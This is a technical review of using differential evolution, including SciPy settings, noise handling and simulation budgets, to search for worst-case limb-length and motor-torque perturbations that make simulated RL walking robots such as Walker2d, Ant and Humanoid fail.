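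Another option is current-to-pbest/1, which moves each target towards a randomly chosen member of the best few candidates, so that one lucky score matters less. Boks and colleagues used the best 5 per cent, or the best three if that was more. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) built on the same formula in *Learning Adaptive Differential Evolution Algorithm from Optimization Experiences by Policy Gradient*, using reinforcement learning to train a neural network that sets F and CR during the search. They cite earlier advice to keep F between 0.4 and 1 and CR between 0.5 and 0.7, and the common belief that F should be large early on and small towards the end.

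Drawing F at random, as Otomo and colleagues did, also lets a small population produce more varied mutants. With 14 candidates, r1 and r2 can be any of 156 ordered pairs drawn from the 13 candidates other than the target, so best/1 with a fixed F can produce at most 156 different mutants for that target. With a random F, each pair can produce any mutant along a line segment.

### Candidates outside the box

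Mutants often land outside the box. Suppose a walker has seven lengths, the first population is spread evenly over the box, and δ_best lies four-fifths of the way from the centre to a face in every component. With F = 0.8, each component of a mutant then has a 38 per cent chance of landing outside, and about 97 per cent of mutants have at least one such component. The repair rule therefore affects nearly every trial.

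In the worked example, the mutant's torso component was 0.064 and the upper bound was 0.05. Clipping moves the component to 0.05. Reflection moves it as far inside the bound as it was outside, giving 2 × 0.05 − 0.064 = 0.036. A uniform redraw replaces it with a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. Resampling discards the whole mutant and picks a new r1 and r2 until every component is within bounds. This uses no simulation time, but in the case just described it would take about 29 attempts on average. Boks and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts before clipping.

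Only clipping puts candidates exactly on a face of the box. This helps a lot when the worst case lies on that face, because the search settles those components early and has fewer left to explore. It can hurt when the worst case lies inside the box, because once all candidates hold +0.05 in some component, the differences in that component are zero and it stays at +0.05. Reflection keeps more variety and still produces many candidates close to the face. Resampling favours short steps and steps that point inwards, so it approaches a face slowly.

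The evidence is mixed in a way that fits this account. *The importance of being constrained* (Kononova, Vermetten and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier comparisons. One found that clipping and reflection work well when the optimum is near the bounds, and that they beat a uniform redraw with 30 variables but not with 10. Another found clipping the most effective rule overall on four mechanical design problems. A third found that clipping reduces variety, while a redraw discards useful information. In the tests by Boks and colleagues, however, clipping ranked first in only 2 of 140 combinations of algorithm and function group, compared with 38 for resampling and 11 for reflection.

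For robots, a worst case at or near the bounds is plausible, because a larger error in a part often does more harm. The walker lengths that Azakami and colleagues found at ε = 5 per cent include +4.73, +4.82, +4.59 and −4.74. Clipping is therefore a reasonable first choice, but researchers should report which rule they used. Kononova and colleagues argue that nobody can reproduce a result without knowing the rule, and they found that many papers on new versions of differential evolution omit it.

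### Using SciPy

Most people will use an existing routine, and the obvious one in Python is `differential_evolution` in the SciPy library. Its defaults are close to the published settings:

| Setting | Otomo and colleagues | SciPy default |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | best/1/bin | best/1/bin |
| F | random, 0.5 to 1 | random, 0.5 to 1, one draw per generation |
| CR | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New δ_best takes effect | immediately | immediately |
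| First population | uniform random | Latin hypercube |
| Component outside the box | clip | uniform redraw |
| Final polishing | none | gradient-based |

A Latin hypercube divides each parameter's range into NP equal slices and puts one candidate in each slice, so it covers the ranges more evenly than independent draws.

Otomo and colleagues also use SciPy's default population of 15 candidates per motor, so they may well have used SciPy's routine. If so, their program redrew components that fell outside the bounds, although their pseudocode clips them. The published perturbations also suggest redrawing. None of the 8 motor values that Otomo and colleagues list, or the 74 lengths and thicknesses in Azakami and colleagues, is exactly on the bound, which would be surprising if the searches had clipped. If they redrew instead, settings slightly worse for the policy may exist on the faces of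 the box. Anyone with such a result can check by moving the components that are almost at the bound all the way to it and scoring the new setting.

The routine minimises, and the aim here is the lowest return, so the function should hand back the average return with its sign unchanged. People used to reinforcement learning, where the aim is to maximise, may add a minus sign out of habit. The search then finds the bodies on which the policy does best. A safety margin or a success rate also goes in unchanged, while a failure rate needs the minus sign. A call for the seven lengths might look like this, where `run_episode` is the user's own function and returns the return of one episode:

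```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import differential_evolution

eps, D, M = 0.05, 7, 50

def average_return(delta):
    lengths = nominal * (1 + delta)
    return np.mean([run_episode(policy, lengths) for _ in range(M)])

result = differential_evolution(
    average_return,
    bounds=[(-eps, eps)] * D,
    strategy="best1bin", mutation=(0.5, 1), recombination=0.7,
    x0=np.zeros(D),        # include the nominal body
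    maxiter=100,           # generations
    tol=0, atol=-1,        # switch off the stopping test
    polish=False,          # no gradient steps at the end
    rng=1)
```

`result.x` then holds the worst perturbation found, and `result.fun` holds its average return. `result.population` holds the whole last generation, which can show whether the same parts of the perturbation matter across candidates.

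Two defaults work badly with a noisy return. The first is the stopping test. SciPy's documentation says the search stops when the standard deviation of the population's scores falls to 1 per cent of the absolute value of their mean, which can happen far too soon. If a policy gets about 4,000 on almost every body, with a spread of 30 from noise, the ratio is 0.75 per cent. The search then stops after one generation and reports success, even if a small region of the box makes the robot fall. If the score is a success rate, the spread is zero until a candidate fails, so the search stops at once.

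The test can also take a very long time to trigger when the noise in each average is several per cent of the mean, or when the score is a safety margin whose mean is near zero. The default limit is 1,000 generations, which for seven lengths allows 105,105 evaluations, or more than five million episodes at 50 each. Fixing the number of generations in advance is better. In SciPy's current source code, setting `tol` to zero and `atol` to a negative number switches the test off. Setting both to zero is not quite enough, because a population with identical scores still passes. With the test off, `result.success` will be `False` at the end of every full run, which here only means that the search used all its generations.

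The other unsuitable default is polishing. After the last generation, SciPy runs a gradient method, L-BFGS-B, from the best candidate and estimates the gradient by changing each component by about 10⁻⁸. If repeated averages for the same body have a standard deviation of 20, the error in the estimated slope is nearly three billion, so the steps that follow are random. SciPy keeps the polished point if its score is lower and the method reports success, so it can report a point as the worst case because its average was low by chance.

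A user can also pass SciPy a custom `strategy` function that clips each trial before returning it. The function must set F and CR itself, because SciPy does not pass them to it. It should also clip to just inside the limits, since rounding could otherwise leave a component slightly outside and cause SciPy to redraw it.

The remaining options mainly save time. `workers=-1` spreads the candidates over all processor cores, and `vectorized=True` passes a whole generation to the function at once, for simulators that can run many bodies in parallel. Both update δ_best only once per generation, as in the original method of Storn and Price, so the search may need a few more generations. The `constraints` option can hold the conditions on mass and inertia, so SciPy runs no episodes on impossible bodies.

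## Setting the simulation budget and handling noisy returns

Simulation accounts for nearly all the cost of a search. Every generation scores NP trials over M episodes each, so G generations require

$$\text{trial episodes}=NP\times G\times M$$

Scoring the first population adds another NP × M episodes. Rescoring each target before comparing it with its trial roughly doubles the total. For the walker, Azakami and colleagues used 14 candidates, 100 generations and 50 episodes per score, which gives 70,000 trial episodes, or 140,000 with rescoring. Their pseudocode rescores the targets, but SciPy's routine keeps the old scores. Anyone who reports a search should therefore give the total number of episodes as well as the three settings.

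Ayabe and colleagues ran 30 generations, with about 100 episodes to score each candidate. For Ant, with 120 candidates per generation, that comes to about 360,000 episodes. Otomo and colleagues instead set a time limit of 1,250 minutes for Ant and 2,250 minutes for Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 17 joints. A time limit allows a fair comparison of methods on one computer, but the same limit allows a larger search on a faster computer.

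### Population size

The number of candidates per parameter differs more than sevenfold across published studies. Azakami and colleagues used about two. The torque studies used 15 per joint, or 45, 90, 120 and 255 candidates for robots with 3, 6, 8 and 17 joints.

A small population may start with no candidate near the worst case. Suppose the parameter values that make the walker fall occupy 1 per cent of the search box. A random first population of 14 has a 13 per cent chance of including a candidate from that region, while a population of 105 (15 per parameter) has a 65 per cent chance. Later generations can still find the region, but a small population has fewer difference vectors for creating mutants and loses diversity sooner.

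With a fixed simulation budget, a larger population leaves fewer generations. At 50 episodes per score, 70,000 episodes allow 100 generations of 14 candidates or about 13 generations of 105. Each candidate can improve at most once per generation, so 13 generations may be too few for the population to converge. Storn and Price suggested 5 to 10 candidates per parameter. For the walker, that means 40 generations of 35 candidates to 20 generations of 70.

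### How noise misleads the search

If the returns for one body have standard deviation σ, the average of M episodes has a standard error of σ/√M. With σ = 500 and M = 50, this is about 71. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 100. If the true means of two candidates differ by 50, the search therefore ranks them wrongly about 31 per cent of the time. To choose M, the engineer can decide on the smallest difference Δ that matters and compute

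$$M=2\left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where z sets the accepted risk of a wrong ranking: about 10 per cent for z = 1.3 and 5 per cent for z = 1.645. Ranking those two candidates correctly 95 per cent of the time would take about 540 episodes each.

σ depends on the robot, the policy and the setting. Ayabe and colleagues measured it over 1,000 episodes. For unperturbed robots, it ranged from 2 for one policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot, to 2,611 for a policy on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. It can also change a lot during a search. Between the nominal setting and the worst setting found, it fell from 449 to 4 for another Hopper policy and rose from 989 to 1,748 for an Ant policy.

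The noise is often largest at the edge of a failure region, where the robot falls in some episodes but not others. If it falls in half its episodes, returning 300 when it falls and 4,000 when it doesn't, its returns have a standard deviation of 1,850. A robot that falls at once in every episode gets nearly the same return each time. A pilot run of 100 episodes at the nominal setting and at each of 20 random ones uses 2,100 episodes, or 3 per cent of the walker budget, and gives a range for σ.

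### Lucky scores

The lowest average return in a search is usually low partly by luck. If all 1,400 trials in a walker search were equally bad and each average had a standard error of 71, the lowest average would be about 235 below the true mean. In a real search the candidates differ, which reduces this selection bias, but late in the search many of them are nearly equal. A bias of 235 hardly matters if the return has dropped from 4,000 to 700, but it could account for most of a drop from 4,000 to 3,700.

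Luck also affects which candidates survive. Suppose a candidate with a true mean of 2,000 scores 1,800 by chance, and the program never rescores it. A trial with a true mean of 1,900 should replace it, but must score 1,800 or less to do so, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. If the program rescores the candidate before the comparison, the trial wins 84 per cent of the time. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) describes how rescoring smooths the noise but adds to the running time in evolutionary algorithms generally.

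Rescoring the targets does not fully protect a best/1 search from noisy returns. In the Chiba pseudocode, the score stored with δ_best stays the same until a trial beats it, so a candidate that scored well by chance can remain the centre of every mutant for many generations. Rescoring δ_best once per generation and averaging only the new scores, without the one that made it the best, fixes this. With 14 candidates, this adds 7 per cent to the trial episodes.

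Evidence on how well differential evolution copes with noise is mixed. Das and Konar (2005), in *An Improved Differential Evolution Scheme for Noisy Optimization Problems*, report that Krink, Filipic and Fogel (2004), in *Noisy optimization problems*, found it did worse than an evolutionary algorithm when the function was noisy and accuracy mattered. In their own tests, Das and Konar added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to five functions, four of them with 50 variables, and allowed 100,000 evaluations. Ordinary differential evolution beat the evolutionary algorithm on two functions and lost on three.

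They then drew F at random between 0.5 and 1 and accepted a trial only if it beat its target by a margin that grew with the noise. The new version did better on four functions, in one case reducing the final value from 42.3 to 1.27, and slightly worse on the fifth. Because they made both changes at once, the results don't show how much the margin contributed. In a robot search, the margin would also stop the population from drifting across flat regions. It would make a lucky score even harder to replace unless the program rescores targets.

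A single lucky score affects CMA-ES less than it affects best/1. Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues (2017) explain in *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* that CMA-ES moves to the average of several good candidates, which dilutes the effect of any candidate wrongly included among them.

### Shared random seeds

If two candidates face the same random starting positions, and the policy uses the same random numbers to choose its actions, some of the luck cancels out. The standard error of the difference between their averages becomes

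$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{M}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their returns on the same seeds. In the example above, ρ = 0.8 would reduce this error from 100 to 45 and the wrong rankings from 31 to 13 per cent, without any extra episodes. The correlation may be much lower for a walker, because a slightly different body can turn a stumble into a fall, so it is worth measuring first.

A program can also keep the same seeds throughout the search. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe an early example, PEGASUS, which researchers used to train controllers for helicopters and a blimp. It fixes the random numbers in advance, so the score has no noise. However, the search can overfit to those numbers. If it minimises the average over 50 particular starts, it may find a body that trips from several of them but walks well from most others. Rescoring with the same seeds can't reveal this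 because it returns the same number. It is safer to draw new seeds for each generation, use them for all of that generation's trials and targets, and keep a separate set for the final test.

Shared seeds work only if the simulator gives the same result whenever it runs with the same seed, and simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) may not. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a ball rolling into a stack of 27 cubes with all seeds fixed. Of seven simulators, only Genesis and MJX gave the same outcome in every parallel copy and every run. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill gave different outcomes across copies, but the same set of outcomes in every run. MuJoCo Playground varied between runs, while MuJoCo Warp and Madrona varied between both copies and runs. *GPUSimBench* attributes the differences to rounding errors that depend on the order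 of parallel calculations and grow through repeated contacts.

### Giving close comparisons more episodes

A trial whose average return is clearly higher than the target's doesn't need all 50 episodes. If σ is 500, the target averages 2,000 over 50 episodes, and the trial averages 3,000 over its first 10, the gap is nearly six standard errors. The program can drop the trial and skip the remaining 40 episodes, a technique known as racing. Checking after every episode makes it more likely that a good trial is dropped by chance, so the threshold should be strict, such as three standard errors. If the two are still close after 50 episodes, the program can continue up to a cap of, say, 200.

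Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, instead decide how long to measure each candidate before measuring it. They had in mind experiments on people wearing exoskeletons, where a measurement takes minutes and going back to an earlier setting takes extra time. Their method, AS-CMA, predicts how much a candidate's score will differ from its nearest neighbour's by multiplying the distance between them by the average slope of recent scores. It measures a candidate for longer when the predicted difference is smaller. They recommend z = 1.3 in the formula above. With σ = 500, a predicted difference of 200 would then require about 21 episodes, and a predicted difference of 50 would require 338.

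The tests of AS-CMA used four simulated problems. Three had four parameters each: a model of walking with an ankle exoskeleton and two standard test functions. The fourth was a simple bowl-shaped function with 20 parameters. AS-CMA was run 100 times on each problem and compared with CMA-ES using fixed measurement times between 0.5 and 5.5 minutes. It came within 5 per cent of the minimum and stayed there in 393 of the 400 runs. It reached that range 24 to 65 per cent faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed time for each problem, though on one problem the difference could be chance (p = 0.14). This is a demanding comparison because the best fixed time varied from 2 to 4 minutes, and a user would not know it in advance.

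They also tested an older method that measures every candidate briefly, then spends the rest of a fixed budget on the candidates most likely to change the next step. It was 13 per cent quicker than AS-CMA on the bowl-shaped function but took about four to seven times as long on the other three problems.

These gains may not carry over to differential evolution. The noise in the tests was proportional to the score, and the tests used CMA-ES, which sorts a whole generation. Differential evolution compares each trial with its own target, so an adapted version of the method would have to use the distance between the two. Returning to a candidate in a simulator also adds no overhead, so racing, which uses actual scores instead of predictions, is probably the simpler choice.

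Adaptive rules are not always better than a fixed number of samples. In the multi-objective tests of *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025), a fixed number did better than the new adaptive rule in 22.4 per cent of cases and worse in 20.7 per cent. In *Uncertainty And Evolutionary Optimization* (2014), moderate resampling improved most results, but very heavy resampling made them worse.

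A simple compromise is to raise M on a schedule. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) proves that, for a class of evolution strategies, a large enough constant M preserves fast convergence when the noise shrinks quickly enough near the optimum. The Hopper policy whose standard deviation fell to 4 may meet that condition, but the Ant policy does not. For noise that persists near the optimum, Chiu, Lin and colleagues recommend 1.01ⁿ evaluations at iteration n in *Differential evolution for strongly noisy optimization* (2015). A walker search that starts at M = 20 and raises M at that rate would reach M = 54 by generation 100 and use about 48,000 trial episodes instead of 70,000.

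### Choosing and scoring the final setting

After the last generation, the program should choose the setting that appears worst and then run new episodes to measure its return. These episodes correct the reported return, but another setting may still be worse.

Giving every candidate the same number of extra episodes when choosing among them wastes episodes. *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments* (Jaśkowski and Kotłowski, 2008) compares this approach with two alternatives, one of which is a tournament that repeatedly scores the remaining candidates and discards the poorer half. With 16 candidates and 50 episodes per candidate in each round, the tournament uses 1,500 episodes and gives each finalist 200. Running 200 episodes for all 16 would take 3,200.

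The other alternative adds one episode at a time, either to the current leader or to the rival hardest to distinguish from it. This method did best in most of the paper's simulations. With 128 candidates, resampling every candidate equally took 5 to 10 times as many evaluations to choose as well. According to the paper, such methods are unnecessary when there are few candidates and little noise.

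The chosen setting then needs fresh episodes, because its earlier scores helped to select it. Averaging 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of about 16 when σ = 500. Otomo et al. and Ayabe et al. both used 1,000 episodes. Azakami et al. computed 1,000 new averages of 50 episodes each, for a total of 50,000 episodes on a single body. Selection bias should therefore not affect the returns these papers report for their final settings.

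### Converting episodes into time

At the limit of 1,000 control steps per episode, 70,000 episodes take 70 million control steps. The time this takes depends heavily on the simulator. The table converts speeds from three papers into search times for full-length episodes. Jia and Wu (2026), in *MuJoCoUni*, ran ordinary MuJoCo on 16 threads of one processor and counted physics steps, of which Walker2d takes four per control step. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) gives speeds for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in MJX. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) gives the speed of a single humanoid with a learned controller in the loop.

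| Set-up | Steps per second | 70,000 episodes | 140,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, 16 CPU threads (Jia and Wu) | 1.2 million (physics) | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Humanoid, 16 CPU threads (Jia and Wu) | 290,000 (physics) | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Humanoid, MJX, very simple collision shapes (*LocoMuJoCo*) | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Humanoid, MJX, other settings (*LocoMuJoCo*) | 7,600 to 72,000 | 16 minutes to 2.6 hours | 33 minutes to 5.1 hours |
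| One humanoid with a learned controller (*BiGym 2.0*) | 360 to 550 | 35 to 54 hours | 71 to 108 hours |

The first four rows exclude the time the policy takes to compute its actions, but all these robots are more complex than Walker2d. At the quadruped's speed, Ayabe and colleagues' 360,000 Ant episodes would take about 25 minutes, with five physics steps per control step. In 2022, Otomo and colleagues allowed 1,250 minutes for each search on the same robot.

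Contact slows GPU simulators most. On one consumer GPU, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues measured 1.9 million steps per second in MJX for a robot arm moving at random, but only 5,340 for 27 falling cubes. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), the speed fell from 2.03 million steps per second for a pole on a cart to 8,860 for pushing a soft body. Published speeds are also measured in different ways. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) contrasts Isaac Gym's 150,000 simulation steps per second on one GPU with Isaac Lab's over 900,000, which comes from eight GPUs and includes the learning updates. Timing a few hundred episodes of the actual task gives a better estimate of speed than these published figures.

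A search over body shapes also needs a simulator that can run different bodies in parallel. Jia and Wu gave each copy its own model, which can have different limb lengths, and lost almost no speed once 256 to 512 copies were running. One generation of the walker search has 14 × 50 = 700 episodes, enough to run that many copies at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues list Isaac Lab, ManiSkill, Madrona and Genesis as able to run differing environments in parallel, and MJX, MuJoCo Warp and MuJoCo Playground as unable to. Users of the last three would need to check whether they can at least vary the searched parameters within a batch. Early falls also save less time in a batch, because the batch runs until its longest episode ends unless the program starts new episodes in place of the finished ones.

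When a search takes minutes, the easiest way to reduce noise is to run more episodes. Raising M from 50 to 500 lengthens the four-minute search to about 40 minutes and cuts the standard error from 71 to 22. Racing and adaptive sampling are worth the extra programming mainly when the simulator is slow.

### When to stop

The engineer should fix G in advance and set aside part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for choosing and scoring the final setting. An engineer who only wants to know whether any failure exists can stop as soon as new episodes confirm one.

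Stopping earlier requires evidence that the search has stalled. The lowest score so far is a poor guide because it keeps falling even when the candidates don't improve. With 14 equally bad candidates per generation and a standard error of 71, the lowest score will be about 185 below the true mean after 10 generations and 235 below after 100. The rescored average of δ_best is a better guide, and the program might stop if this average has not dropped by more than two standard errors of the difference in 20 generations.

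The search can also stop when the candidates are almost identical, for example when the standard deviation of every component is below 1 per cent of ε. A new search from a different random population is then a better use of the remaining episodes.

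## What the search found in simulated walking robots

The two Chiba studies, by Azakami and colleagues and by Otomo and colleagues, appeared back to back in the proceedings of a 2022 IEEE conference, and their policies and simulator date from that time. Both used simulated robots from Gym and trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. Each policy chose its actions from the current observation alone, so it could not use past observations to detect that a leg was longer. Some newer policies do have a memory. The one in *LocoFormer* (2025) adapts using a long history, and when the experimenters attached stilts to a real robot's legs, it took a few unsteady steps and then walked stably. Policies that cannot adapt are still fragile. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026),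 such a policy got rapidly worse as a simulated robot's joint limits and trunk mass moved away from their nominal values.

### Body shape

Azakami and colleagues searched lengths and thicknesses separately, so each robot has two results.

| Robot | Lengths | Thicknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | falls from ε = 0.05, where the drop is 82% | smaller drop |
| Ant | falls from ε = 0.05, where the drop is 60% | no significant effect |
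| Humanoid | falls from ε = 0.01, almost zero at 0.1 | falls from ε = 0.01, almost zero at 0.1 |

On Walker2d and Ant, the thickness search did less damage than the length search, even though thickening a part adds about twice as much weight as lengthening it by the same percentage. This suggests that the main cause is more likely the proportions of the legs than their weight.

At ε = 0.05, the walker's worst lengths included a right thigh 4.8 per cent longer than normal and a left thigh 4.7 per cent shorter. The right lower leg was 4.6 per cent longer and the left 3.8 per cent shorter. This made the right thigh 10 per cent longer than the left, and the right lower leg 9 per cent longer, although no part had changed by more than 5 per cent. The feet changed by less than 0.4 per cent.

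Azakami and colleagues conclude that the lost symmetry throws the robot off balance, and their animation shows it falling. But Walker2d cannot leave its vertical plane, so it must fall forwards or backwards. It may fall because the longer leg meets the ground earlier than it did in training and the shorter one later. Swapping the left and right values would test whether the side matters. If the swapped body walks well, the problem is having the longer leg on one particular side, rather than unequal legs as such.

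On Ant, the search lengthened two diagonally opposite legs, the right front and the left back, and mostly shortened the other two. The unmodified robot pushes itself forward with that same diagonal pair and uses the other legs for support. With the longer legs, the modified robot pitches back and forth.

The thickness values for Ant range from −4.5 to +4.4 per cent with no obvious pattern, and the return hardly changed. When a search finds no real drop in return, the differences between candidates are mostly noise, so its final values are not evidence of which parts are weak.

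Humanoid did worst, with a return near zero at ε = 0.1. Since it earned 4 points for every step it stayed up, it probably fell almost immediately. In the thickness search at ε = 0.05, the head grew by 2.2 per cent while nearly every other part became thinner. Azakami and colleagues explain that the heavy head pulls the robot over backwards.

That may be right, but the other values make it less certain. The search could have enlarged the head by 5 per cent but enlarged it by less than half of that, which is odd if the head's weight caused the fall. It also made the left thigh 1.7 per cent thicker and the right one 4.9 per cent thinner, which at constant density makes the left thigh about 14 per cent heavier than the right. Scoring two more bodies, one with only the head changed and one with only the thighs changed, would show which change matters more.

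*Adversarial Body Shape Search for Walking Robots*, a Japanese conference paper by Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), reports common shape changes in three very different robots. In the longer study's tables, the closest thing to a common change is unequal leg length. Humanoid has it too, with a right thigh 8 per cent longer than its left.

The study does not compare these bodies with random ones, so it does not show whether the search found a rare weakness that random testing would probably have missed. If most random changes of up to 5 per cent also removed most of the walker's return, the policy would be fragile almost everywhere and the search would have added little. Testing 100 random bodies would have added only 7 per cent to the walker search's 1,400 trials.

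### Motor torques

Otomo and colleagues compared differential evolution with random search and finite-difference descent. They gave all three methods the same time on each robot and averaged 100 episodes per score. Random search keeps the worst of many uniformly drawn settings. Finite-difference descent starts from the unmodified robot and repeatedly adjusts all the motor settings by a step down the estimated slope.

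On Ant, differential evolution found the lowest return and converged fastest. On Humanoid, it only matched random search.

Noise probably hurt the finite-difference method. On Ant, each slope estimate takes nine scores, each averaged over 100 episodes. Ayabe and colleagues later trained an Ant policy in the same way, and its returns had a standard deviation of 989 on the unmodified robot. With that spread, the difference between two 100-episode averages has a standard error of about 140. This noise can easily hide the slope near the nominal setting, where small changes in torque hardly matter. The method also rescales every estimated slope to the same size, so it takes a full step even when the estimate is pure noise.

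Otomo and colleagues do not give the step sizes, and better-tuned ones might have improved the result. Random search has no such settings, so differential evolution's lead over it on Ant is easier to trust. Still, they plot only one curve per method, and the methods could have ranked differently in repeated searches.

Ant's return fell markedly at ε = 0.3 and above, but not at 0.1 or 0.2. This is partly reassuring, because Kollmorgen's tolerance on its servo-motor data is ±10 per cent, and the search found no serious weakness within that range.

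The next table lists the worst torques found for Ant at ε = 0.5 beside the worst lengths at ε = 0.05. We assume that the motor numbers in the torque study follow Gym's model file, where leg 1 is the left front leg and leg 4 is the right back leg.

| Leg | Thigh length | Lower leg length | Foot length | Hip torque | Ankle torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left front | −1.9% | +0.3% | −4.7% | −1% | +9% |
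| 2, right front | +3.1% | +4.7% | +4.9% | +44% | +35% |
| 3, left back | +2.1% | +4.2% | +4.9% | +33% | +45% |
| 4, right back | −2.7% | −0.5% | −2.2% | +49% | +47% |

All the large torque changes are increases. An engineer who thinks of a motor fault as a loss of strength would not have tested this setting. Otomo and colleagues explain that the extra torque pushes the robot upwards too hard, and that having three strong legs and one normal one unbalances the walk. In most of the 120 candidates in the last generation, the largest changes were to the hip and ankle of leg 4, which the robot mainly uses for walking.

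The penalty on the scaled signals may also favour torque increases. Ant loses half a point per step for each unit of squared torque signal. If each of the eight signals has a mean square of 0.25, the penalty is 1 point per step, or 1,000 over a full episode. The torques in the table would raise it to about 1,790 even if the robot walked as before. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the animation shows Ant falling. Reporting distance walked and time to a fall alongside the return would show how much of the drop came from the penalty.

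The table also suggests that the two studies used Ant policies with different gaits. In the shape study, the right front and left back legs did the pushing. In the torque study, the main leg was the right back one, which had only a supporting role in the shape study. Both studies used PPO and the same reward for Ant, so two training runs can apparently produce policies that depend on different legs. A list of the worst parts for one policy may therefore not hold for another policy on the same robot.

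The torque study shows its returns only as plots, but Ayabe and colleagues give figures for their own PPO policy on Ant. Its average return was 5,698 on the unmodified robot, 4,975 with torque changes drawn at random for each episode (ε = 0.5), and 2,654 with the changes that differential evolution found. Random changes therefore reduced the average return by 13 per cent, and the worst changes found reduced it by 53 per cent.

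The size of the drop also depends on how the policy was trained. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.3, the worst setting found for a PPO policy reduced its return by 12 per cent, while the worst found for a policy trained with soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, reduced its return by 63 per cent. The policies trained on recorded data lost even more on HalfCheetah and Ant.

### Why Humanoid's return did not fall

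On Humanoid, the torque search found no drop in return at any ε up to 0.5. Otomo and colleagues suggest that Humanoid learned not to fall because it fell often during training, and that changes in torque may affect its walk less because it has fewer feet on the ground than Ant. Other results from the same laboratory fit neither explanation well. Shape changes of 1 per cent lowered Humanoid's return, though a policy that had learned in general not to fall should cope with slightly different limbs. Hopper has only one foot, yet a PPO policy for it lost 86 per cent of its return when Ayabe and colleagues searched its torques at ε = 0.3.

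Another possible reason is clipping. Gym limits Humanoid's control signals to ±0.4, compared with ±1 for Ant. If the policy outputs 1.0, the motor receives 0.4, even when the search scales the output to 0.5 or 1.5. A policy whose outputs are mostly far beyond the limit would therefore look robust in this test, although an actually weaker motor might make it fall. Counting how often the outputs exceed the limit would show whether this happened.

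Some evidence goes against clipping as the explanation. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attack for walking robots*, searched for harmful limits on joint torque instead of scaling the signals. They again found a large drop in performance on Ant and judged Humanoid robust. Lowering the limit weakens a motor that is already running at its limit, so clipping alone should not have protected Humanoid in that search. However, they searched for small changes, which may have been too small to affect Humanoid.

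It is also possible that the search missed a harmful setting. One piece of evidence against this is that the return stayed flat at five values of ε. Another is the shape study, where differential evolution found harmful changes to 19 thicknesses of Humanoid with a population of 38. The torque search had fewer parameters (17) and a larger population (255), so the number of parameters alone would not explain a failure. But harmful shapes may have been so common that any search would have found one.

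Random search can put an upper limit on how common harmful torques are, but it cannot rule them out. If none of 1,000 random settings causes a clear drop, then with 95 per cent confidence harmful settings fill less than 0.3 per cent of the box. If Humanoid fell only when six particular motors were each in the worst third of their range, the harmful settings would fill 0.14 per cent of the box. A search of 1,000 random draws would miss them all about a quarter of the time.

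A simple control would be to repeat the search at ε = 1, where motors can lose all their torque. Harmful settings exist there, because a robot with no torque collapses. If differential evolution found one quickly, the flat result at ε = 0.5 would be more convincing, and if it didn't, the engineer would know the search was at fault.

### Comparing shape with torque

Humanoid tolerated torque changes of up to 50 per cent in one study, but its return fell with shape changes of 1 per cent in the other. This suggests that a policy's robustness is specific to a class of parameters, so tolerating changes in motor torque is no evidence that it will tolerate changes in limb shape.

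However, the two Humanoid policies were trained with different rewards, which weakens the comparison. Azakami and colleagues gave 5 points per unit of speed and 4 for each step upright, while Otomo and colleagues gave 3 and 5. Speed therefore counted about twice as much relative to staying upright in the shape study, which may have produced a faster but less stable gait.

Ant allows a fairer comparison because both studies used the same reward for it. Length changes of up to 5 per cent reduced its return by 60 per cent, while torque changes of up to 20 per cent had no marked effect. This gives the general point some support beyond Humanoid. But the Ant policies apparently differed too, and a proper test would require running both searches on the same policy.

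### What the studies left out, and later searches

Neither group reports how many policies it trained or how often it repeated a search. Training several policies would show whether a weakness comes from the robot's design or from a single training run. In *Draft* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring robot designs, the researchers trained each four-legged design ten times from independent random seeds and perturbed the inertial parameters after training.

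Neither group tested a worst case on a real robot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the torque study in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, and add that Ant is a simplified model and that extreme torque failures are uncommon. The last point is fair at ε = 0.5 but applies less to the shape study, at least for Humanoid. A 1 per cent change in a 300 mm thigh is 3 mm, only slightly more than the ±2.5 mm allowed by the coarsest class of ISO 2768.

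Shi and colleagues instead trained a second policy to disturb a walking controller with small errors in its commands and in its estimate of its own orientation. In simulation, the second policy could also push the robot. It was rewarded for making the robot fall, not for lowering its return. The disturbances could unbalance a leading controller even on flat ground. Shi and colleagues confirmed the attack on a real ANYmal robot, so weaknesses found in simulation can carry over to hardware. However, these disturbances varied over time and did not alter the robot's body or motors.

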